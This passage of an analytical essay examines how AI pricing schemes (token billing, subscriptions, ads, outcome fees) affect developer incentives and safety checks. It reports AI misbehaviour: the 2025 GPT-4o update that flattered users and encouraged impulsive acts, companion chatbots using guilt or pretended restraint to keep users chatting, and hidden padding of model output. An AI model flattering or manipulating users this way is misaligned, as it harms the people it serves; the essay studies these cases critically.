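But their total leaves out third-party harm. In the example, long reasoning avoids 20 wrong answers in every hundred. If each wrong answer also did more than $1.75 of harm to outsiders, the avoided harm would outweigh the 35 cents and make long reasoning the better choice overall. Reasoning that looks wasteful to the customer may therefore be worthwhile for safety. But the seller would be choosing it for the revenue, and would do so even where it prevented no harm.

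A seller can also lower its costs without changing its revenue by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of commercial gateways, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The audit found undisclosed model substitution and billing deviations of up to 62.8 percent. Substitution is a more direct safety problem than padding because developers test particular models for dangerous behaviour, and a customer who chose a model because of those tests may be using one that never went through them.

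### Making answers longer

Chen and colleagues study sellers that count every token correctly but secretly make the model write more. A signed receipt would not expose this, because the model did generate the tokens. The researchers tested five methods on four open models, using 500 multiple-choice science questions. On every model, each method made answers at least 10.2 times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. An AI judge rated most answers from three of the methods as natural. It rated fewer answers from the two most aggressive methods as natural, including only a quarter of the answers from one of them.

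Such large multiples depend on the normal answers being short. The largest average increase was 720-fold, and since the researchers capped answers at 4,096 tokens, the normal answers there must have averaged fewer than six tokens. A coding agent that already writes thousands of tokens has much less room to grow before a customer notices. It is more important that accuracy barely changed, because customers could not detect the padding by checking whether the answers were right.

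The researchers instead detect padding with an audit that sends each question twice, once as it is and once with a request to show the reasoning steps. An ordinary service gives a much longer answer the second time, but a service that already pads its answers gives one of similar length, because further requests for length have little effect on it. The audit uses 20 questions, or 40 requests, and needs no access to the model.

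In tests on the four open models, the audit detected padding 85.1 percent of the time. That figure averages over sellers that padded between none and all of their answers, so it understates how often the audit catches sellers that pad every answer. With 50 questions, the average rose to 94.4 percent. False positives averaged below 2 percent under each of three ordinary configurations, although one model reached 7.3 percent when it was instructed to be a helpful assistant.

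Chen and colleagues then audited 15 live services, all unnamed third-party sellers of access to GPT models, and flagged 7. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, we would expect fewer than one flag by chance. But the researchers had calibrated the audit on open models, and GPT models may respond differently to a request for reasoning steps. Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly at the threshold. The audit flagged none of the four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini, and 7 of the 11 that advertised newer models, so some flags may reflect how the newer models write rather than what the sellers did. But services advertising the same model sometimes got different results, which suggests that the seller can affect the result. The researchers say that a flag is not proof of intent, and they had no access to the services' systems.

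### What holds token use down

Price competition can encourage sellers to misreport token counts. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco and colleagues imagine a new seller that offers the same model as an honest one at a lower price per token. If the new seller charged 20 percent less per token and reported 25 percent more tokens, it would earn as much per answer as the honest seller and attract customers who compared only advertised prices. Customers who compared the cost of finished tasks would see no saving.

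Many large customers now make that comparison. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* reports that executives increasingly send everyday work to the cheapest model that can do it and save the most capable models for difficult tasks. Customers can also limit reasoning directly. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains how to set the effort level and instruct a model to reason less often. These controls work against padding by an otherwise honest developer, but a seller that misreports its token counts could ignore them.

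Developers have often cut token use. Claude Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as its predecessor and generated fewer tokens, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The investor Tunguz compared several releases and found that Opus 4.5 used 76 percent fewer tokens than Claude Sonnet to reach the same result, so a task that cost $1 with Sonnet cost about 40 cents with Opus, despite Opus's higher price per token. Gemini 3 used 74 percent fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5. Opus 4.7 was the exception, using 47 percent more tokens than Opus 4.6. If developers were simply trying to maximise token use, they would have little reason to release and advertise models that use far fewer tokens.

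A shortage of chips also weakens the incentive to pad, which is strongest when a seller has idle chips. *Test-Time Compute Games* assumes that a seller always earns more by using more computing on a task. In its example, one task with long reasoning uses $1.00 of computing and earns a profit of 25 cents. The same computing could serve four tasks with short reasoning, for the same total profit. When customers are waiting for capacity, the seller therefore gains nothing from long reasoning, and it could probably charge more for the short tasks because customers get better value from them.

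Contracts and reputation also restrain providers, but Velasco and colleagues doubt that these are enough. They point out that carmakers falsified emissions data despite strict regulation and well-known brands, and that the AI market includes many small sellers with less reputation to lose. Such cases are a good reason not to rely on reputation alone, but they are not evidence about any AI developer. None of the studies above examined bills from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for false counts or deliberate padding. These companies have an incentive to overcharge, and they control everything that the customer cannot see. An investigator would need a company's internal records, or receipts that the company could not alter, to show that it had overcharged in these ways.

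### When customers cut tokens

In the simulation by Xu and colleagues described earlier, a thrifty supervisor used far fewer tokens on software repairs but solved fewer of the hardest ones. On grade-school mathematics, however, it cut tokens from about 2,400 to 1,300 per problem, and the success rate rose from 89.8 to 92.2 percent. On short programming problems, it saved only about 700 of 5,400 tokens, and the success rate on the hardest ones fell from 73.8 to 69.6 percent. Extra checking seems mostly wasted on easy work but often useful on hard work.

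In another experiment on software repairs, the researchers let the supervisor and the agent write notes after a round of training and use them on new tasks. The thrifty pair then used about 91,500 tokens per task, compared with 262,700 for the pair told to keep working, and succeeded more often even on the hardest repairs (26.3 percent against 21.1 percent). When only the agent kept notes, the thrifty pair succeeded less often on those repairs (25.9 percent against 32.8 percent). Customers may therefore be able to save tokens safely if the people or systems supervising the agent learn which checks matter.

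In these experiments too, the researchers prescribed the supervisors' behaviour, so the results don't show that per-token billing causes waste. Customers can also encourage waste themselves. Xu and colleagues simulated a firm that kept the employees who used the most tokens and another that kept those who solved the most tasks per dollar. The two firms produced work of similar value, about $7,800 and $8,200, but the first spent $21,000 and the second $5,600. (The wages and task values behind these figures are assumptions.)

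Per-token billing creates a safety problem because customers cannot tell from a bill whether tokens went to useful checks or to padding. A developer earns more by adding checks, as the worked example showed, but a customer who suspects padding may lower the effort setting or cap the budget, and lose the checks as well. A developer could reduce this risk by itemising its bills to show how many tokens went to reviewing a plan or testing a result, but it would also need a way to prove that the items were accurate.

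Some alternatives to counting tokens would treat safety measures as a cost. Axios describes a proposal by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that businesses judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar". OpenAI's models are among the most expensive, so the company has an interest in moving attention away from token prices. Friar would include human review in the cost of each task, and would count fewer corrections and fewer escalations to people as signs of a better return. By that measure, an agent that stops to ask before deleting files looks worse than one that goes ahead, unless the customer also counts the harm that asking prevented.

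## Flat subscriptions and advertising: usage limits and engagement

Under a flat fee, the developer saves money by cutting token use, which mostly doesn't benefit the customer. But the developer loses the whole fee when a subscriber cancels, so it also has a reason to keep subscribers happy, or at least paying.

A simple formula combines the two:

profit per subscriber = (monthly fee − monthly computing cost) / monthly cancellation rate

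Suppose a hypothetical plan costs $20 a month, the average subscriber uses $8 of computing a month, and 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 20 months and brings in $240 of profit. If the developer shortens the model's reasoning and saves $2 a month per subscriber, it gains as long as monthly cancellations stay below about 5.8 percent. If it instead makes the assistant more pleasant, so that people use another $1 of computing a month but only 4 percent cancel, profit per subscriber rises to $275. That profit is the same whether people stay because the assistant gives better advice or because it flatters them.

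A heavy user who costs $30 a month to serve loses the developer $10 a month on a $20 subscription. The developer therefore wants to please light users and to limit, reprice or lose heavy ones. Its most profitable subscribers are those who hardly use the service. Advertising revenue, by contrast, increases with use.

### Caps, cheaper models and shorter reasoning

Caps are the most visible response to heavy users. Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans have a weekly allowance, and subscribers can use only half of it on the Fable models, the company's most capable. Ultra, which costs $200 a month, is the new name for Max 20x, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The weekly allowance did not change with the name, and Anthropic now lists it as ten times Pro's. Anthropic is also being sued over how it described these plans. *Anthropic must face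 Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Courthouse News report that a US judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed over the promise of "5x or 20x more usage". The ruling does not decide whether the promise misled anyone.

With a usage cap, the same subscription plan can discourage the developer from running extra checks for some subscribers and reward it for running them for others. The extra check in the earlier worked example adds $0.20 of computing to a task that already uses $1.00. If a subscriber stays well below the cap, the developer pays that 20 cents. If a subscriber always uses the full allowance, total computing stays the same, so the check costs the developer nothing, but the subscriber completes a sixth fewer tasks. Subscribers who continue past the cap pay API rates, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. If those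 rates are twice the computing cost, the developer earns 20 cents on the check, as it would under token billing.

Developers can also save money by moving subscribers to cheaper models. Until June 2026, GitHub let users of Copilot, its coding assistant, continue on a lower-cost model after they used up their allowance of premium requests. Anthropic's page on usage credits recommends its smaller Haiku and Sonnet models for most tasks, but that advice is for people paying by the token, so following it reduces Anthropic's revenue as well as its costs.

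Shorter reasoning is harder for subscribers to observe because they don't get an itemised bill. A model that reasons half as long just seems faster to them until it makes a mistake. The formula predicts that a developer will shorten reasoning where subscribers are least likely to notice. Checks for harm to outsiders are an obvious candidate for cutting, because skipping them need not make the answer worse for the subscriber.

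### The repricing of agents in 2026

Flat fees worked for chatbots because people's own pace limited how much they used them. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* (2026) notes that people type slowly, read the answers, take breaks and go home, while an agent can keep working until the task is done. In early 2026 many Claude subscribers were running such agents through OpenClaw, a free program that connects a model to a user's messages, calendar and files.

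On April 4, Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using their plans' allowances in OpenClaw and said it would extend the rule to other outside tools. Subscribers could still use Claude in those tools if they paid for what they used. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, gave reasons that concern cost and capacity, not safety. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, he said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API.

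The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices, compared with $200 a month for the most expensive plan. This comparison overstates Anthropic's loss, since API prices include a margin and the plans already had caps. The article also cites analysts who put the gap between subscription and API prices for heavy agent users at more than fivefold. Anthropic softened the cutoff with a one-time credit worth a month's fee and discounts of up to 30 percent on prepaid use.

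Claude Code also runs long tasks but stayed in the plans, so cost alone doesn't explain which tools Anthropic excluded. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own product and then locking out the open-source alternative. Wanting to save computing and wanting to favour its own tools would both have led Anthropic to the same rule, so we can't tell from the episode how much each mattered.

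In May, Anthropic announced a compromise that would let outside tools back into the plans but have their usage draw on a separate monthly credit (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026). From June 15, the credit would be $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, according to Zed (2026), whose code editor many Claude subscribers use. Zed estimated that agent users had been getting 15 to 30 times as much usage from subscriptions as the same money would buy through the API, so the change was a large price rise for them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* adds that unused credit would not carry over to the next month.

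The proposed boundary did not depend on how much computing a task used. A person typing into Claude Code would draw on the subscription, while a script that started the same program with the command "claude -p" would draw on the credit. Anthropic would in effect have kept the flat fee for work with a person at the keyboard and metered the rest. (How payment affects the length of unattended work is the subject of a later section.)

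The change never took effect. Anthropic paused it on June 15, saying it wanted to fit the plans better to how people use them. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that the reasons were commercial. OpenAI was reportedly considering steep cuts to its API prices, and Anthropic was preparing to go public and could not risk losing customers. The outlet's interpretation is plausible because OpenAI was already trying to win over Claude's heaviest users to Codex, its own coding agent. If it is right, competition can keep a developer from charging agent users the full cost of their usage.

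The current rules are less clear than the word "paused" implies. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), updated on October 7, says that "claude -p" and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, still draw on the subscription when a user signs in with a plan. The June note on the same page says the same of third-party apps. But Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending their users' requests through a subscription. In July, a blogger who signed in to Claude from an outside coding tool got a notice that such use "is billed per token", according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). The flat fee therefore seems to cover outside agents mainly when they run through Anthropic's own software, as The Decoder says OpenClaw users had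 been doing since April.

On June 1, GitHub (2026) replaced Copilot's allowance of premium requests with credits that users spend at each model's token prices. Monthly fees stayed the same, and each plan now includes credits equal to its fee, $10 for Pro and $39 for Pro+. Only automatic code suggestions remain unmetered. GitHub explained that a quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost a user the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the extra cost of the long sessions. It also ended the fallback to a cheaper model, so users who run out of credits must now buy more or stop using the metered features.

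Of these companies, GitHub stated most clearly that a flat fee leads to usage limits. In its announcement, it said the new billing reduces "the need to gate heavy users" and promised to loosen limits once the billing was in place. Neither GitHub nor Anthropic reported changing a safety measure because of the new prices. However, customers now pay for Copilot's code reviews, which serve as a check, in both credits and minutes on GitHub's automation service. Teams that watch their budgets may therefore order fewer reviews, even though agents are writing more of the code.

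### Training on approval

Wanting to keep subscribers could lead a developer to train models that please people more than they help them. The best-documented case of such a model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare bad effect could reach many people.

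OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

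Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and it chose to go by the users' approval rather than the testers' impressions. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI later said that the launch had been the wrong decision, promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, and began adding sycophancy tests.

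This shows that training on approval can produce a harmful model and that a company may trust approval over its own experts, but it doesn't show that subscriptions were the cause. OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue or cancellations. The company looked at "usage patterns" in trials with users, but it doesn't say that they influenced the decision. Free users received the same model as paying ones, and a company that sold only tokens could also have trained on thumbs-up data, since its customers also want answers they like. We could blame the flat fee only if we knew that OpenAI gave approval more weight because approval predicted renewals, which only its internal records could show.

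### When users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, give more direct evidence about engagement. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes how De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, and colleagues studied the apps' replies when a user tries to leave. They had a GPT model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with an app and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

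The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent at PolyBuzz, 57 percent at Talkie, 31 percent at Replika, 26.5 percent at Character.ai and 13.5 percent at Chai. The study's headline figure of 37 percent is the average of these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental wellbeing and produced no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the average to 31 percent. In some replies, the chatbots told users that they were leaving too soon. In others, they claimed to be hurt, demanded an answer, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

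The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
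| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea not to abandon the companion | 0.93 | 42 |

The study reports that engagement rose by up to 14 times, measured by the number of messages participants sent after the chatbot hinted that it had more to say. The increase is this large because hardly anyone wrote again after an ordinary goodbye. Time spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. Participants stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Three quarters of a sample of those who wrote again repeated that they wanted to leave.

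In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say that they would quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the reply was needy or coercive. The experiment measured stated intentions, not actual cancellations, but if people act on those intentions, such replies hurt a subscription business, which pays for the extra messages and then loses the subscriber. The business might still use them if it judged its product by session length, or if longer sessions built a habit that outweighed the irritation.

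The random assignment shows that the replies caused people to stay longer, but not why the companies' apps produce them. The apps differ in purpose and audience as well as in how they earn money, and six apps are too few to separate these factors. Flourish's clean record may reflect its focus on wellbeing rather than its revenue model. A better test would randomly assign one app's new users to a subscription or an ad-funded version, let the company tune each version for profit, and compare how the two versions reply when users say goodbye.

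### Advertising as a comparison

Advertising changes the arithmetic of a goodbye. Suppose a reply costs half a cent to generate and an ad-funded app earns an average of one cent from ads on each reply. The hint of something more to say brought about 3.4 additional messages per person. Replying to them would cost a subscription app 1.7 cents, while the ad-funded app would make a profit of 1.7 cents. Both might lose the user later, but only the ad-funded app earns something right away. (The costs and ad rates are invented.)

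We might therefore expect advertising to be worse for safety in general, but research on social media suggests a more complicated answer. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model a platform that decides how much offensive material to remove. Its users range from 0 to 1 according to how extreme their posts are. All of them dislike posts more extreme than their own, and the more extreme users enjoy posting more. If the platform removes everything above a threshold y, the benefit to a remaining user at position x is:

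benefit = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

Here αx is the pleasure of posting, v is the pleasure of reading like-minded posts, and the last term is the annoyance from posts between x and y when everyone in that range takes part. An ad-funded platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. A subscription platform chooses a fee and earns it from each user who joins.

Removing extreme posts drives away the people who write them but attracts milder people who would otherwise stay away. The ad-funded platform finds this worthwhile when α is below √(2v), and it then sets the threshold at √(2v). The subscription platform moderates in fewer cases, but when it does, it removes everything above √(2v/3), a threshold about 42 percent lower. With v at 0.32, the formulas give these results:

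| | Ad-funded platform | Subscription platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users care little about posting (α = 0.2) | Removes the most extreme 20% and keeps everyone else | Removes the most extreme 54% and keeps everyone else |
| Users care more about posting (α = 0.5) | Removes the most extreme 20% and keeps everyone else | Removes nothing, and only the most extreme third join |

The subscription fee explains both differences. It keeps out mild users, who get the least from the platform, and the users who remain are less bothered by extreme posts. Cleaning up the platform then attracts fewer new customers, so the owner may choose not to moderate. If the owner does moderate, a cleaner platform and a lower fee can together bring mild users back, which makes strict moderation more profitable. Subscription platforms should therefore tend to be either the most extreme or the least extreme.

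A platform's source of revenue also affects its incentive to make its filters accurate. In the model, a subscription platform always gains from better moderation technology because it can charge for the improvement. An ad-funded platform may not gain, because a more accurate filter can leave it with fewer users.

Liu and colleagues also compared 103 real platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the rest, ad-funded platforms tended to have less restrictive written policies. Both findings fit the model, but the researchers call them preliminary. Two platforms is a very small sample, and a written policy may differ from what moderators remove.

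The model applies poorly to AI assistants. On social media, one person's offensive post puts off other users, which makes moderation profitable. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question is private, so it puts off no other users unless it becomes news. The model also counts users rather than the time they spend, so it does not cover engagement, and it leaves out harm to people outside the platform. As in the model, though, an ad-funded developer gains from having a very broad audience, so it has a reason to avoid scandals that would drive ordinary users away. Advertisers may add to that pressure. Liu and colleagues mention a separate model by Madio and Quinn in which a platform moderates to attract advertisers who care about the content around their ads.

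OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and said the ads would not influence the chatbot's answers. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would stay free of ads, partly because advertising rewards a company for keeping people engaged. Subscriptions also reward engagement, as the formula at the start of this section shows, but only to the extent that it prevents cancellations.

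Outsiders could partly test a promise like OpenAI's if a developer shows ads on some plans but not on others. They could send the same questions to the same model on both kinds of plan and compare the answers, including how often they encourage the user to keep talking. This would detect whether the developer treats users on the two kinds of plan differently, but not whether advertising affected the model's training, because both groups use the same model.

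## Payment for outcomes: how a successful result is defined and verified

A subscriber pays the same fee whether an answer is right or wrong. Under outcome-based pricing, the seller should lose its fee for a wrong answer, but that happens only if somebody notices the mistake. Buyer and seller therefore have to agree on what counts as success, who gets credit for it, who checks it, how to bill and how to settle disagreements. The most detailed public terms come from customer support, where the buyer is the business that deploys a support agent and the user is the person who asks it for help.

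### Defining success

According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a user can confirm one of Fin's $0.99 resolutions by writing something like "OK thanks", but a conversation also counts as resolved if the user doesn't reply. When Fin runs on other companies' help-desk software, the silence must last 24 hours after the last answer, according to Fin. Silence counts even if the user gave up in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

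A user's silence counts as a successful result only after Fin has given an actual answer, so there is no charge if Fin asks a clarifying question and the user never replies. When a user is about to leave anyway, Fin therefore earns 99 cents by guessing at an answer instead of asking a question.

Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, which it released in July 2026. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports the exact rule, as given by Prasad Raje, who runs the product. The user and agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, and the user's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The session must also end without the user escalating to a person, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive. A user who says nothing more counts as satisfied once the session passes two hours in chat or 10 minutes by phone. Asked about users who close the tab and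 go to a competitor, Raje said that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next."

Salesforce advertises that it charges nothing if the user asks for a person. Raje's rule is slightly less generous because it seems to allow the $2 charge after an escalation if the user's last feedback is positive.

Zendesk, another support-software company, has a stricter test and bills only for "verified" resolutions. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (Zendesk, 2026) separates these, in which further signals confirm a satisfactory result, from "contained" resolutions, in which the agent handled the request without a person. If the user gives no feedback, Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and then has an AI model evaluate the conversation.

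| | Fin | Salesforce Help Agent | Zendesk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | $2 | About $1.20 to $1.50 with a volume commitment |
| When silence counts as success | After 24 hours on other companies' help desks | After 2 hours in chat or 10 minutes by phone | After 72 hours, if an AI evaluation agrees |
| Fee when a person takes over | None, unless the buyer set up the handover as the goal | None, unless the final feedback is positive | None |

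All three definitions depend on the user's reaction or on the conversation. Suppose a caller impersonates an account holder and persuades the agent to reveal that person's home address. The caller thanks the agent and leaves, and the seller collects its fee. The account holder took no part in the conversation, so nothing in it would show the harm.

### Credit and verification

A user may get help from the agent, a staff member and the buyer's help pages, so the contract needs a rule for deciding which one solved the problem. Sher says Fin is still credited for its answer if a staff member then joins or closes the conversation, as long as the user hasn't asked for more help. Under the terms for Fin's own help desk, Fin also bills for a resolution when a user asks for a person, Fin first asks for some details, and the user goes quiet. Salesforce has the opposite problem, since it may earn nothing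 when its agent does most of the work before an escalation.

The fee at stake is larger in sales work. Fin charges $9.99 when it finds that a prospective customer meets the buyer's criteria and routes them accordingly, but only $0.99 when it finds that they don't. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, so the seller earns $9 more if Fin decides that a borderline customer qualifies.

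The seller also runs the check in each of these contracts. Fin and Salesforce apply rules to the conversation record, which a buyer can read and audit, but the rules count a user's silence as satisfaction. An AI judge could recognise a bad answer that the user didn't complain about. Zendesk uses one for billing, and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* also includes an AI judge's approval in its definition of a resolution. But a buyer can't easily tell whether the seller has made such a judge lenient. *Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*, based on a briefing from Salesforce executives, advises buyers to settle in writing who decides what counts as a resolution, because sellers may game any measure that determines their pay.

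### Bills and disputes

Many outcome contracts include a fixed payment. On other companies' help desks, Fin costs $49 a month, which covers the first 50 resolutions, and unused ones expire. A buyer with 10 resolutions therefore pays the same as one with 40, as under a flat subscription. Salesforce sells prepaid packs of at least 1,000 resolutions, according to Mansfield, a consultant who advises companies on software contracts. Salesforce executives also described versions with unlimited resolutions for a price per login or per member, so an additional resolution would bring in no extra money.

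The fee may not cover the seller's costs either. Fin launched at $0.99 per resolution, though its maker expected each one to cost $1.21 (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*). The company paid for the computing whether or not Fin succeeded, so a success still left it better off than a failure, but the obvious way to make a profit was to make answers cheaper to produce. The company's chief executive says Fin later reached the margins of an ordinary software business.

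If a user returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. This corrects some of the cases where a user's silence was wrongly counted as a success. The rule doesn't mention users who phone instead, or who never discover that the answer was wrong. Buyers can look up every conversation that Fin charged for.

In a dispute with Salesforce, the buyer can get session counts and full transcripts to check whether Salesforce applied its rules correctly. A buyer who accepts that Salesforce followed the rules but thinks the answers were bad has no obvious remedy. Mansfield recommends writing a remedy into the order form for cases where the reported resolution rate doesn't match the buyer's experience.

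### OpenAI's pilot

Fin, Salesforce and Zendesk sell finished support products, but OpenAI trains the models itself, so its trial of outcome fees is more relevant to developers' incentives. The Information reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in recent months begun offering these fees to some major customers for tasks such as handling support interactions. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026). In September, the Chinese financial site 中金在线 reported in *和众汇富研究手记：OpenAI试水效果定价* (2026) that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had said the company was testing prices based on business results.

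OpenAI hasn't published the pilot's terms, prices or customer names, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. Outsiders therefore don't know whether silence counts as success, whether OpenAI or the customer judges the result, or whether harm to others reduces the fee. There is also no public evidence that the pilot changed any safety measure.

Under outcome pricing, OpenAI would bear the cost of failed attempts. To break even, it would need to charge at least the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate for each success. If an attempt costs $1.00 and succeeds half the time, the fee must be at least $2.00. TNW expects defining success to be the harder problem as OpenAI moves from support to longer tasks, where people may disagree about whether the work is complete.

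### Paying a share of the result

A support fee is all or nothing, but a buyer could also pay more for better work. In Sreenivas and Larson's contract, mentioned earlier, the seller receives a share α of the output's measured quality and secretly chooses its model and token use. For one model, they assume that quality rises with the number of tokens x, but more slowly as x grows:

quality = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

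M is the highest quality the model can reach, expressed as its value to the buyer, and k describes how quickly the model approaches that limit. If each token costs the seller c, then:

seller's profit = αM × (1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

The first token adds about αMk to the seller's payment. The seller will start work only if this is more than c, which means that its share must exceed the activation threshold:

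τ = c / (Mk)

Above the threshold, the seller adds tokens until the last one brings in just what it costs. At that point e^(−kx) equals τ/α, so the buyer gets a quality of M × (1 − τ/α). A higher share buys better work but leaves the buyer with less of its value:

buyer's gain = (1 − α) × M × (1 − τ/α)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives 1 = τ/α², so the buyer's best share is √τ.

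With τ = 0.04, the buyer offers 20 percent and gets 80 percent of the model's maximum quality. A seller that received the whole value would choose the efficient level, at which buyer and seller together gain the most, and deliver 96 percent. The buyer's best offer leads the seller to use exactly half as many tokens as that, and costs the two of them about 11.5 percent of their possible combined gain. The buyer still prefers it, because a larger share would give away more than the extra quality is worth. (For comparison, if a resolved support request saves a business $5 in staff time, Fin's $0.99 is also a share of about 20 percent.)

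The seller also chooses which model to run, and it picks the more profitable one. At the best number of tokens, its profit from a given model is M × (α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)). If the better model has the lower activation threshold, the seller always uses it. Otherwise the seller starts with the cheaper model and may switch to the better one at some higher share.

As an invented example, suppose the better model has a τ of 0.04, while a cheaper one has a τ of 0.01 but can reach only 80 percent of the better model's maximum quality. The seller then uses the better model only if its share is at least about 51 percent. If the buyer offers 20 percent, expecting the better model, it gets the cheaper one. Offering 51 percent would leave the buyer only 45 percent of the better model's maximum value. The buyer does better by offering 10 percent, which is √τ for the cheaper model, and keeping 65 percent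 of that same value. So the buyer knowingly pays for the worse model, even though the better one would produce a larger combined gain. The rule √τ gives the right share for a model only if the seller would choose that model at that share.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to small open models and set the token costs themselves. For three pairs of models from the same family, the theory predicted the switch at shares of 26, 37 and 73 percent on mathematics problems. A learning algorithm that acted as the seller, and was not given the formulas, switched at 29, 41 and 82 percent. The theory therefore roughly predicts what a profit-seeking program would learn to do, but nobody has tested it on a real developer.

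The measure leaves out harm to third parties. If the seller saves tokens by dropping a check that protects strangers, neither the buyer's gain nor the seller's profit falls. Even the "efficient" level counts only the buyer's gain and the seller's profit. The main model also assumes that the buyer can measure quality for free.

### When checking costs money

The cost of checking a result can cancel out the gain from buying it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the seller can run either a free model that produces nothing useful or a model that costs $1 and produces $2 of value. The buyer can tell them apart only through an inspection that costs $1. Paying $1 for the work and $1 for the inspection uses up the full $2 of value, so the buyer gains nothing by buying.

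Their remedy is to start with a cheap check and pay for a thorough one only after certain results. They tested this on data from 805 prompts answered by three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the thorough one was a comparison with an answer from GPT-4, priced at the cost of human judges. They assumed that a winning answer was worth $2 to the buyer. In the best contract, the buyer runs the thorough check only on short answers, pays $0.47 for each one that wins, and pays $0.03 for every long answer. This gives the seller enough reason to run GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models, and leaves the buyer with $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than under the best contract without the two stages.

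That contract works because short answers are better evidence of which model the seller used. An answer's length doesn't show whether it is dangerous, and the buyer would pay three cents for a harmful long answer without reading it. A buyer worried about harm would need a different way to choose which answers to inspect, and would probably need to pay for more inspections.

A second analysis used coding agents' results on 500 software repairs. The buyer runs two tests on the agent's work and can then pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, the best contract has the buyer run the extra eight if the work passed both of the first two. If tests cost more, the buyer runs the extra eight only if the work failed both, so work that looks successful is the first to go without further testing. If they cost more still, the buyer never runs them.

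The buyer could also inspect at random. In theory, it could spend almost nothing on inspection by inspecting very rarely and promising an enormous payment whenever the work passes, but no real buyer could make that promise credibly. Saig and colleagues consider a more practical rule under which inspection can only lower the payment. For example, a company might pay for code that passes its first tests, inspect a tenth of the modules, and deduct money if it finds a security flaw. The deduction could also cover harm to outsiders, if the inspectors look for it and the buyer has a reason to pay them to.

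### Buyers who can leave at any time

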